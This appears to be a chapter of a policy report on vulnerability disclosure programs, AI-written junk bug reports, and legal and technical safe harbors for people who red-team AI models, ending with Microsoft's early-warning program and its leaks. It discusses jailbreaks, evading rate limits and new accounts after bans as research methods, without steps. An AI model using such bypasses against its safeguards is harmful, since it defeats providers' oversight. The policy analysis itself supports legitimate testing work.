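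Large companies pay much more. Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*, reports that Microsoft paid a record sum to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each. SecurityWeek reports that Google also paid a record amount in 2025, $17.1 million. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that payouts across HackerOne rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Payouts depend on the size of each bounty as well as the number of flaws, so they are only a rough measure of what the programs find.

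The share of organizations with a disclosure policy is harder to estimate. The directory FireBounty lists 52,235 policies, but that count alone doesn't give the share. In 2018, HackerOne could find no policy at 93% of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. That figure is old, and HackerOne sells disclosure programs. Organizations that have a policy don't always pay researchers, and pwnkit found that about half of the 590 programs offered no money.

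### Open and invitation-only programs

An open program gets reports from people nobody would have thought to invite, but its staff has to read every report. Invitation-only programs get fewer but better reports, from people with a track record. Many companies run both and recruit from the open program for the invitation-only one.

In 2023, GitHub published clearer criteria for joining its private bug bounty program, which it had run for about five years. In July 2026, it shifted most of the bounty money to that program. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), the company cut public rewards by at least half at every level of severity. A critical flaw now earns a fixed $10,000 in the public program, where it previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. Invited researchers get at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, as well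 as faster replies and closer contact with GitHub's engineers.

GitHub (2026) bases invitations on the quality of a researcher's earlier reports. Judging researchers by their record is more open to outsiders than checking employers or certificates, because a gifted teenager can qualify by finding serious flaws. But newcomers need open programs to build that record, and they have fewer places to do so if those programs pay less or close.

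Background checks help establish who a researcher is and whether a court would have jurisdiction over them. A record of good reports shows skill and some honesty, but it doesn't establish either of these. Hack the Pentagon checked researchers because it was about to pay them public money, and Synack checks them because some of its clients let testers into private systems.

### Theft and extortion

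The best-documented theft from a disclosure program was by an insider. In 2022, a HackerOne employee who sorted incoming reports copied some and sent them to the affected companies under another identity to collect a second bounty. The employee had access to the reports from April 4 to June 23 and contacted seven customers, according to The Stack. Vumetric's *Rogue HackerOne employee steals bug reports to sell on the side* (2022) relays HackerOne's statement that the employee received bounties in "a handful of disclosures".

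On June 22, a customer asked HackerOne to investigate a report that had arrived outside the platform, resembled an earlier one, and used what GBHackers describes as intimidating language. HackerOne identified the employee and cut off access in under 24 hours, and had dismissed the employee by June 30, according to The Hacker News' *HackerOne Bug Bounty* (2022). Before the customer's request, the company's own monitoring had apparently missed the thefts for eleven weeks.

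The employee's copied reports could pass as ordinary duplicates because researchers often find the same flaw independently. Stenberg has noticed that AI tools produce very detailed duplicates of each other's reports, so a close match is weaker evidence of copying than it was in 2022, and theft may be harder to detect.

A disclosure program can also disguise extortion. In 2016, two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and kept the breach from the public for a year. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. HackerOne's guidance excludes research done for extortion, but that exclusion does little when the victim calls the payment a bounty. The case is also an exception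 to the Senate document's claim that criminals gain nothing from disclosure programs.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Before chatbots, writing a plausible vulnerability report took hours, which deterred most bogus submissions. AI removed almost all of that work. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts an example from a talk by Stenberg. In May 2025, curl received a report of a "novel exploit" with a demonstration and output from a debugging tool, but the function it described did not exist in curl and the debugging session was fake.

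Until 2024, somewhat more than 15% of reports to curl had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025, fewer than 5% did. Stenberg tried to make reporters declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. He considered charging an entry fee but decided it would be a burden to administer and would keep out some people with real findings. On January 31, 2026, curl ended the bounty, which had offered between $500 for a minor flaw and $10,000 for a critical one.

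Stenberg suspected that the bounty was attracting junk reports, but the evidence is mixed. Data from HackerOne showed no comparable rise at other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member said that reports to their project had increased by 600% although it had never offered a bounty.

The results after January are also hard to interpret. In late February, Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) reported that submissions had fallen substantially. The project's move from HackerOne to GitHub for reporting may have contributed, though it moved back in March because GitHub's system lacked features it needed. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk reports were no longer a problem and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025,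 and almost all of the reporters used AI. Ending the bounty may have driven away some careless reporters, but AI tools also improved over the same months, which would also explain why people who still used AI were now sending good reports.

Good reports took more work than bad ones, because someone had to fix the problems they described. By May, curl was getting more than one good report a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them. During one stretch in October, curl received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026).

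The project then stopped keeping most flaws secret. Since October 26, it has asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, a change Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. He hopes outsiders will help assess and fix the flaws, but concedes that attackers get more time to exploit them. This is in effect a return to full disclosure for minor flaws, this time at the maintainers' request. By mid-November, people had filed more than 50 public reports and the project had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, according to the November 14 issue of *Daniel's week* (2026). The work per report has not decreased, and it is too early to tell whether the outside help will make up for the risk.

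Careful AI users can also add to the load. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. For the remaining claim, the suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The project had signed up because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl, but Stenberg said it might reconsider if the findings stayed this trivial.

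### How other programs responded

Some programs stopped accepting submissions, which shuts out valid reports as well as invalid ones. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which it said were invalid. Markovic (2026) notes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google promised an update in early 2027. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards and paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, also halted submissions. It explained that discovery had outpaced open-source projects' capacity to fix flaws, as quoted in Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*.

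Other programs cap reports, as Apple did in June when it limited how many each researcher can have open at once. Researchers who reach the limit reportedly have to wait 30 days before filing again, though they can ask for a higher limit, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. A cap encourages researchers to send their best findings first and applies whether or not they used AI, but it also holds back the most productive honest researchers.

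HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd have turned to stricter vetting and to AI that filters AI-written reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In May 2026, HackerOne also introduced penalties for offenses such as inventing evidence and mass submission. According to pwnkit, a first offense brings a final warning, a second brings a 12-month suspension, and a third brings a permanent ban. None of these organizations has published figures showing whether its measures reduced bad reports without losing good ones.

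Filtering can't do much to reduce the number of real flaws. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to a restricted model, had verified at least 129,000 real flaws by October 2026.

Programs also rarely give explicit permission for automated testing. Of the 590 programs in pwnkit's audit, two explicitly allowed it, 131 banned it, 198 discouraged or restricted it, and 259 did not mention it. A researcher with a capable AI agent may therefore find few programs that clearly authorize her to run it.

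## Safe harbors for people who test AI systems

An online shop's disclosure program invites outsiders to look for security flaws, such as a page that leaks customers' orders. AI models also fail in ways that have little to do with security. A model might invent a criminal record for a real person, or rate job applicants lower because of their race. Researchers usually test for such failures by trying to cause them, which providers' rules often forbid.

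### Terms of service and account bans

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that a company's usage policy lists what users may not do with its model. Breaking the policy also breaches the terms of service, which let the company close the account or take legal action. The paper reports that the terms for most popular systems prohibited jailbreaks, and that companies that claimed to welcome outside research did not state when it was allowed.

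A company can ban someone much more easily than it can sue them. A closed model runs on the company's computers and researchers need an account to use it, so the company can end a project at any time without giving a reason. A banned researcher also loses the account for her other work. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection suspending accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers.

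The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its co-authors. He and the scientist Gary Marcus published evidence that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

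The threat of a ban also affects what people study. Some researchers chose milder tests, such as testing text when images would have been more revealing, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and run without an account. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. As the authors acknowledge, it leaves out everyone who was deterred from starting, so it can't show how much research the rules prevented.

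Longpre and colleagues also compared seven companies' policies as of early 2024 and found an appeals process at three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their rules. Several companies had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

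### A legal and a technical safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under the *legal safe harbor*, a company would promise not to sue anyone who did good-faith research within its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under anti-hacking law and waive any terms that prohibited the research. These promises follow the safe harbors for ordinary software, but they would cover any behavior of the AI system, including output that the usage policy forbids.

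In return, researchers would follow the standard rules of a disclosure program and keep details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The authors' most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. A company embarrassed by a finding has an obvious reason to claim that the researcher acted in bad faith.

A company can give up only its own legal claims. Asking an image generator for some kinds of content, such as child abuse material, can be a crime even when a researcher does it to test the safeguards. Only a government can protect researchers from prosecution for that.

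A company can close researchers' accounts even if it never sues anyone, so under the *technical safe harbor* it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it had penalized wrongly. It could not use its own interests as a reason to restrict research.

A company could let independent reviewers at universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide which researchers qualify before the research starts. Each organization would get its own API keys, the codes that identify whose software is calling the model, and would be responsible for any misuse of the model through those keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as a go-between for researchers who studied Meta's social media data. The authors suggested starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US program through which AI companies already donated credits to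 researchers. They conceded that the plan would work badly if companies chose only a few partners or excluded their critics.

The alternative, for companies unwilling to share control over who gets access, was to let researchers appeal a suspension. The company would publish its criteria and explain each decision, and ideally outside reviewers would take part. Under an appeals process, the company still chooses who gets access, and a researcher may be locked out while she waits for a decision.

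### Misusers who claim to be researchers

The main objection to safe harbors is that someone who wants malware will say he is doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on people's conduct, which a company or court judges afterwards. Someone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules gets no protection, so he is no better off than without a safe harbor. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the paper, Longpre (2024) added that a researcher's compliance with the rules can be verified.

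The reply works well for lawsuits but less well for bans. A company considering a lawsuit has time to examine the evidence, and it has given up only its claims against people who followed the rules. A ban is useful because it stops a misuser before he has finished. If the company waits to see whether he reports a flaw, he may already have his malware. He could also report the jailbreak on time and secretly keep what he got with it.

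Longpre and colleagues accept part of this, writing that a company may have to review an exemption from its usual moderation in advance, or at least after an unfair suspension. A technical safe harbor, unlike a legal one, can't protect a researcher who stays anonymous, because the company has to know which account to exempt from suspension. By 2025, in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues were describing the technical safe harbor as protection for "vetted researchers".

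That is close to verified access, though ideally someone other than the company would do the vetting. It also has the same weakness. Southen was working as an artist when he found the problem, and the paper lists him without an institution. If universities and nonprofits had to approve researchers, he would first have had to persuade one of them to vouch for him.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo to the US Congress, went further and argued that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This was more plausible in June 2024 than in late 2026. Someone who fully bypasses the safeguards on a late-2026 model may get help with a real break-in for as long as the bypass works. A safeguard bypass also preceded the US order of June 2026 to bar foreign nationals. But the memo is right that banning researchers doesn't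 remove the flaws. A ban mainly makes people less likely to report them.

### The copyright exemption refused in 2024

Some researchers also sought protection in copyright law. The existing exemption from Section 1201, the ban on breaking digital locks, covers research into security flaws but might not cover a test for racial bias. In the 2024 rulemaking, a petitioner asked for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of researchers, and a group of academics that included Longpre and Klyman wanted the exemption to cover research into other harmful output as well.

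According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), supporters said that researchers often have to get around account requirements, filters and *rate limits* (caps on how many prompts someone can send), and that each of these might legally count as a digital lock. They argued that the research copies little or no protected material and is fair use. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research.

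The opponents were an app developers' association, the bodies behind copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of rights holders. They objected that the wording was broad enough to cover a disc player with an AI feature. They also said supporters had not identified a lock they needed to break. In their view, the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to waive.

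The Register of Copyrights agreed with much of the supporters' case and thought the research valuable and probably noninfringing, but she recommended refusing the exemption because it would not solve the problem. Researchers had documented the harm done by account bans, but a company can ban a researcher whatever copyright law permits. The Register also quoted Longpre and colleagues' observation that researchers favored Llama 2 because nobody could ban them from it, which suggested that the problem was specific to models that companies host themselves.

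The refusal still helped them in one way. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office took the view that three common techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, getting around rate limits, and opening a new account after a ban. A researcher threatened with a Section 1201 claim over one of these can cite that view in her defense. She would have a weaker defense if she broke encryption for research that wasn't about security.

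Researchers may still face legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Justice Department treats access after a clear cease-and-desist letter as unauthorized, and a company could argue that a ban notice has the same effect. If so, a banned researcher who opens a new account might be safe under copyright law but at risk under anti-hacking law. The Department's good-faith policy is about security flaws, and HackerOne's Ilona Cohen told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Her company had asked the Department for more guidance.

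The Office invited supporters to try again in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 itself was the obstacle. That round is now under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that the Office has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, with the first comments due on December 7, 2026. This overview doesn't list all ten subjects, so it's unclear whether AI research is among them. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security exemption will probably continue until 2030.

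### Reporting a flaw in several models at once

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits and bans still needs somewhere to send her findings. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. In his talk, Longpre said researchers had to hunt for the email addresses of individual employees at each company. Some academics posted their findings on social media first because they feared someone else would publish before them.

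In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group that included software security specialists and lawyers proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and common rules for testers. Standard reports matter more for AI than for most software because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and its developer may change it the following week. The company may be unable to reproduce a failure unless the report records the model version, the prompts and how often the failure occurred.

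The group also called for disclosure programs that cover a broad range of flaws and include legal safe harbors, and for a shared system to send reports to everyone affected. Researchers would not have to search for contacts, but the system would also send working jailbreaks to many more people before anyone had fixed the flaw. A program that accepts reports of any unwanted output could easily get more than its staff can read, as curl did with a much narrower scope.

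### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne (2026) turned some of these ideas into standard wording, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which it launched on January 20, 2026. Companies can adopt it on its own or alongside the Gold Standard, HackerOne's older statement for ordinary software.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research as accessing or using an AI system to test for or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". "Unintended outcome" covers biased and false answers. The definition omits the word "solely", which appears in both the Gold Standard and the Justice Department's policy, so it is less likely to exclude a researcher with a second motive, such as finishing a dissertation.

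As in the older definitions, the researcher must design her work to avoid harm. She must also use the results primarily to make the AI system, or the people who use it, safer. If an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, the employer is the user, so research that protects the applicants may not qualify. Southen's work might not qualify either, because it mainly concerned people whose images the model imitated.

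The statement gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition:

- withholding findings until the company pays
- doing unnecessary damage or taking sensitive data
- copying the system to build a competing product.

The promises apply only to research "reported to us while this program is active", so they don't cover a researcher who goes straight to a newspaper. The Justice Department's definition, by contrast, doesn't require a report to the owner.

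The company then exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with it. This removes the usual grounds for a ban, but the company does not promise to keep her account open, restore it or hear an appeal. The wording also doesn't require the company to identify her as a researcher in its monitoring software. HackerOne's statement therefore provides most of Longpre and colleagues' legal safe harbor but very little of the technical one.

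As under the Gold Standard, the company promises not to sue or report the researcher. If someone else sues her, the company promises to make known that she acted in good faith, but she has to ask for this and the company must have the information.

A company that offers a safe harbor can't make promises for anyone else. Suppose a shop builds its customer service chatbot on another company's model. The shop can authorize tests of the chatbot, but the model's developer hasn't agreed to them and could still act against the researcher.

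Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas new programs get the Gold Standard by default. HackerOne notes that opting in does not add any systems to a program's scope. Adopters get a badge on their program page. The launch announcement named no adopters. It listed Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but that is not evidence that Anthropic adopted the safe harbor.

### What the leading developers offer

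OpenAI and Anthropic both widened their programs after the 2024 proposals. After reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on problems with its models and, in limited cases, to academic research on model safety. Also in 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new jailbreak that worked across a wide range of dangerous topics, though participants had to apply for an invitation. In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues still found that no major developer protected outside testers comprehensively.

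CyberScoop found in January 2026 that both companies closely controlled outside research. OpenAI selected members of its red-team network through an application process, commissioned the work and assigned it to members, some of whom contributed as little as five to ten hours a year. This arrangement gives OpenAI useful expertise, but researchers working on commission don't choose what to investigate. OpenAI also took applications for a separate program on safety and misuse.

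Anthropic's disclosure policy was open to people the company had not selected, but its terms were strict. Researchers had to test only to find a reportable vulnerability and do no more than was needed to prove it existed. They also could not tell anyone else about the flaw without notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. These terms suit testing a server for data leaks better than testing a model for bias, because one biased answer proves little and a researcher may need thousands of prompts to show a pattern.

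By late 2026, Anthropic was also taking jailbreak reports through HackerOne, but only for the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, so this did not help people testing for bias. Broader protection may depend on legislation, because several companies had told Klyman and colleagues by mid-2024 that they would not change their policies until the government required it.

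## Microsoft's early sharing of vulnerability details

Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given selected security companies details of flaws in Microsoft products before a patch is available. No safe harbor provides this information, and attackers would pay for it, so MAPP is an early form of verified access. Microsoft has caught one member breaking its confidentiality agreement and has suspected others of leaks but never publicly proved them.

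### Why a head start helps

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. A patch protects customers who install it, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. A hospital may need days to test a patch before installing it on computers that its wards depend on, and attackers are often faster. *Chinese Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (Coker, 2026) reports that 88% of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 48 hours of disclosure. That figure excludes the many flaws that nobody exploits.

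Security companies can partly protect computers that have not been patched. Their products inspect files and network traffic and can block attempts to exploit a flaw, but only if the companies know what the attack will look like. Microsoft's *Security through Collaboration*, a post about the program's launch, explained that attackers were developing exploits much faster than before and that security companies needed extra time.

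Trend Micro had such a head start in 2025, when its filters protected customers against flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, from May 20, seven weeks before the first patch. Trend Micro learned of the flaws through a hacking contest run by its own Zero Day Initiative, so the example shows how early notice helps but isn't evidence of what MAPP achieves.

### Who qualifies and what they receive

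Under Microsoft's current rules, members must sell security products or services that actively protect its customers. They must write their own protections, show that they can keep the data safe, and sign a nondisclosure agreement. They must also tell Microsoft about any obligation to report vulnerabilities to someone else.

Companies that make penetration testing tools or exploit frameworks are not eligible for MAPP. This makes vetting easier, because no member has a business reason to turn the details into an attack. The exclusion also means MAPP offers little guidance on vetting penetration testers, who need exploits for their work. The hospital's researcher couldn't join either, though she benefits if her antivirus supplier is a member.

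Members receive technical details and occasionally *proof-of-concept code*, which demonstrates a flaw and can give an attacker a starting point for an exploit. In 2025, most members got them 24 hours before the patch was released, and a smaller vetted group got them up to two weeks ahead, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). The program had around 100 members, at least 19 of them Chinese.

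Each member must report 10 days after the patches on how useful the information was, and 30 days after on which flaws it covered. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that fall short. According to its program page, it decides on membership "in its sole discretion", and its published rules don't describe an appeal. Microsoft can also remove a member because of its legal status, as it did with Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020 after the US government imposed export controls on them.

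### The 2012 leak

On March 13, 2012, Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw. Two days later, it learned that someone had published code that could crash unpatched computers. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match what it had sent to MAPP members. Burt (2012) reported in *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* that the code had turned up on a Chinese-language forum.

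In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had breached its nondisclosure agreement and that Microsoft had expelled it. This is the only one of MAPP's three best-known episodes in which Microsoft publicly identified a culprit.

Even so, Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or what DPTech had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DPTech leaked the details deliberately, an employee acted alone, or someone was careless. The damage is also unclear. The code became public after the patch, and when Microsoft first wrote about the code, it knew of no public version that let an attacker take over a computer.

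### The Exchange attacks of 2021

On February 23, 2021, Microsoft sent some MAPP members a notice about unpatched flaws in Exchange, its email server software, along with proof-of-concept code. It released the patches on March 2. Just before the release, at least five hacking groups with suspected links to China stepped up their attacks on Exchange servers, according to Breaking Defense.

The timing led Microsoft to investigate its own program. SecurityWeek, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the program had about 80 member companies, about 10 of them in China. Microsoft would not say whether any Chinese company had received the notice. According to a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal (2025), it later emerged that Microsoft had suspected at least two Chinese members. Microsoft has not publicly named them or presented evidence against them.

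Attackers had been exploiting the Exchange flaws since January, so a notice sent in late February can't explain the first attacks. It could explain why several groups suddenly had the same exploit, but Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak* lists three other possibilities: the groups bought it on an underground market, its creators shared it, or a single organization behind all the groups supplied it. Microsoft was also reportedly looking at a small Taiwanese security company. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft told reporters it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside Microsoft.

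### China's reporting rule

In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies issued a rule on vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. The Exchange attacks happened before the rule, so it can't explain them, but it gave Microsoft a new reason to worry even about members that had done nothing wrong.

The clearest duty applies to companies that supply a product. They must report flaws in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021). Those that refuse to correct a violation face fines of up to 500,000 yuan, roughly $75,000. Duan and Xie say the rule encourages but does not require other people and organizations to report flaws to the government. They say it also forbids researchers to give undisclosed details to anyone overseas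 except the product's supplier.

On that reading, a Chinese MAPP member that learns of a Windows flaw from Microsoft doesn't have to tell the government, because Windows is not its product. Others read the rule more broadly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) describes it as requiring companies and researchers to submit every flaw they discover. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes the duty as covering flaws in products a company uses, which for most security companies would include Windows. A guide by Chinese lawyers, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), applies the two-day deadline to network operators as well.

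The ministry's treatment of Alibaba Cloud supports the broader readings. On November 24, 2021, one of the company's engineers told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that Alibaba did not make and that a huge number of programs use for logging. The ministry heard about the flaw from a third party on December 9, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. It then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly, according to state-backed media quoted in Euronews' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021). The suspension showed other Chinese companies what the ministry expected, though it was not a court ruling on what the law requires. Alibaba Cloud's parent group is also represented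 in MAPP.

Reports to the ministry can reach Chinese intelligence. Cary and Del Rosso traced a route from the ministry's database to the national cyber emergency center, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security. They also cite a 2022 Microsoft report that said the rule had likely increased Chinese use of *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. But they caution that less than a year of data doesn't establish a trend.

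The Wire China found that 12 of the 19 Chinese members were also listed as suppliers to a vulnerability database that the intelligence agency runs. Ten were in the top tier, which requires suppliers to submit at least 20 flaws a year, including three critical ones. This doesn't show that any of them passed on Microsoft's information, and they could meet the quota with flaws they found themselves.

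The earlier Microsoft sends its notices, the more the rule conflicts with the nondisclosure agreement. Under the broad reading, a member that hears about a flaw 24 hours before the patch can wait until Microsoft publishes and still meet the government's two-day deadline, but one that hears two weeks ahead has to break either the agreement or the law. An official could also ask for the details before the deadline, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse.

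Background checks don't solve this problem, because they are meant to find people who intend to misuse what they receive. A member could sign the agreement sincerely and later have to break it by leaking information because its staff must obey the law.

### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

In May 2025, the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa broke into SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin and won $100,000. Microsoft planned to release a patch on July 8. It notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025), and saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on July 7. The attackers eventually breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

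Microsoft blamed two Chinese state-backed espionage groups and a third group, probably based in China, that installed ransomware. Beijing denied involvement, according to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*.

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative called a leak by someone in MAPP "the likeliest scenario". In SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, he pointed out that the program sends its first notices two weeks before a patch, which left time to build an exploit. Because many of the exploit attempts came from China, he thought it reasonable to suspect a company in that region, but he didn't know which one.

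Knowledge of SharePoint's weaknesses wasn't limited to MAPP members and contest staff. ProPublica found that Microsoft engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years and had recently been fixing bugs in the version that the attackers targeted. Microsoft replied that a US-based engineer supervised the team. ProPublica's finding doesn't show that the engineers leaked anything.

A leak also can't account for all the damage. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reports that the July 8 patch only partly fixed the flaws and that Microsoft had to issue an emergency update on July 20. Between those dates, attackers could study the first patch and find ways around it. Early notice might explain the attempts on July 7, but later attackers didn't need it. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but did not publish its findings. A spokesperson, David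 Cuddy, said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

### Limiting what members receive

Microsoft cut back access without publicly establishing that anyone had leaked vulnerability details. From July 2025, it stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which include China. According to Claims Journal, those members would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch.

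By 2026, Microsoft had built this restriction into the program's tiers and slightly relaxed the timing:

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, general information only | Those with a legal or other duty to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Those with no such duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data and have no such duty |
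| Validate | Not stated | Invited members that help test Microsoft's guidance and have no such duty |

An older version of the rules had three tiers, gave every new member 24 hours' notice, and did not mention reporting duties.

The restriction depends on a member's legal obligations, unlike the US order of June 2026, which made nationality a condition of access to AI models. In practice, the restriction mostly affects Chinese companies. They can't reach a higher tier through years of good conduct, but they can stay in the program. Microsoft's 2026 member list still included Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy.

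Six hours is too short for the reporting deadline to force a disclosure before the patch. A general description is much less useful than working code for building an exploit, but it is also less useful for building a defense. Customers of Chinese security products, most of whom had nothing to do with any leak, may now get protection later. Dakota Cary, who welcomed the cuts, had described Microsoft's problem as balancing the protection of users in China against the risk of attacks. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that having Chinese members was still useful because it gave the United States a better view of what China could do. He also saw little sign that anyone was checking which members behaved responsibly.

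The tiers address legal compulsion better than ordinary dishonesty. DPTech broke its agreement nine years before China's rule existed. Under the new rules, a corrupt employee at an American or European member could still sell the vulnerability details it receives five days early.

### Measuring the benefits and tracing leaks

Nobody outside Microsoft can easily judge whether MAPP is worth its risks. The suspected leaks made international news, but the benefits are spread across a huge number of customers, who seldom learn that a filter blocked an attack or that early notice made the filter possible. Members send Microsoft data on how their protections performed, but Microsoft's public descriptions of the program give no totals. A fair comparison would require estimating how many attacks the filters stopped and how many of those would have succeeded if the filters had arrived a day later.

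Tracing a leak is hard because dozens of companies may receive the same details, and an employee can copy them without leaving any evidence that Microsoft can see. There may also have been no leak, because someone else could have found the flaw independently. Microsoft could send each member a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. Cuddy said that Microsoft takes steps "both known and confidential" to prevent misuse. Under the program's rules, the strongest penalty for a member caught leaking is expulsion.

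A company that hosts an AI model can log each account's requests, which gives it better evidence than Microsoft has. Even so, people without approval used Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. And once a model has written an exploit for an approved user, that user can copy the exploit as easily as a MAPP member can copy a notice.

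## Apple's research iPhones and licensed attack software

Apple still owns the special iPhones it lends to security researchers and can demand them back, whereas Microsoft can't take back a vulnerability notice once a member has read it. Companies that make attack software for red teams also screen their customers, but a customer or a thief can copy the software. Criminals have used copies of one such program, Cobalt Strike, in attacks on hospitals and governments.

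### The iPhones Apple lends

An ordinary iPhone runs only software that Apple has approved and isolates each app from the rest of the system. This protects users but hinders researchers, who have to break into the phone before they can look for deeper flaws. They used to rely on jailbreaks, which are hacks that remove a phone's restrictions. The term was applied to AI models much later. Some researchers bought prototype iPhones that had leaked from Apple's supply chain, as the news site Motherboard reported in 2019.

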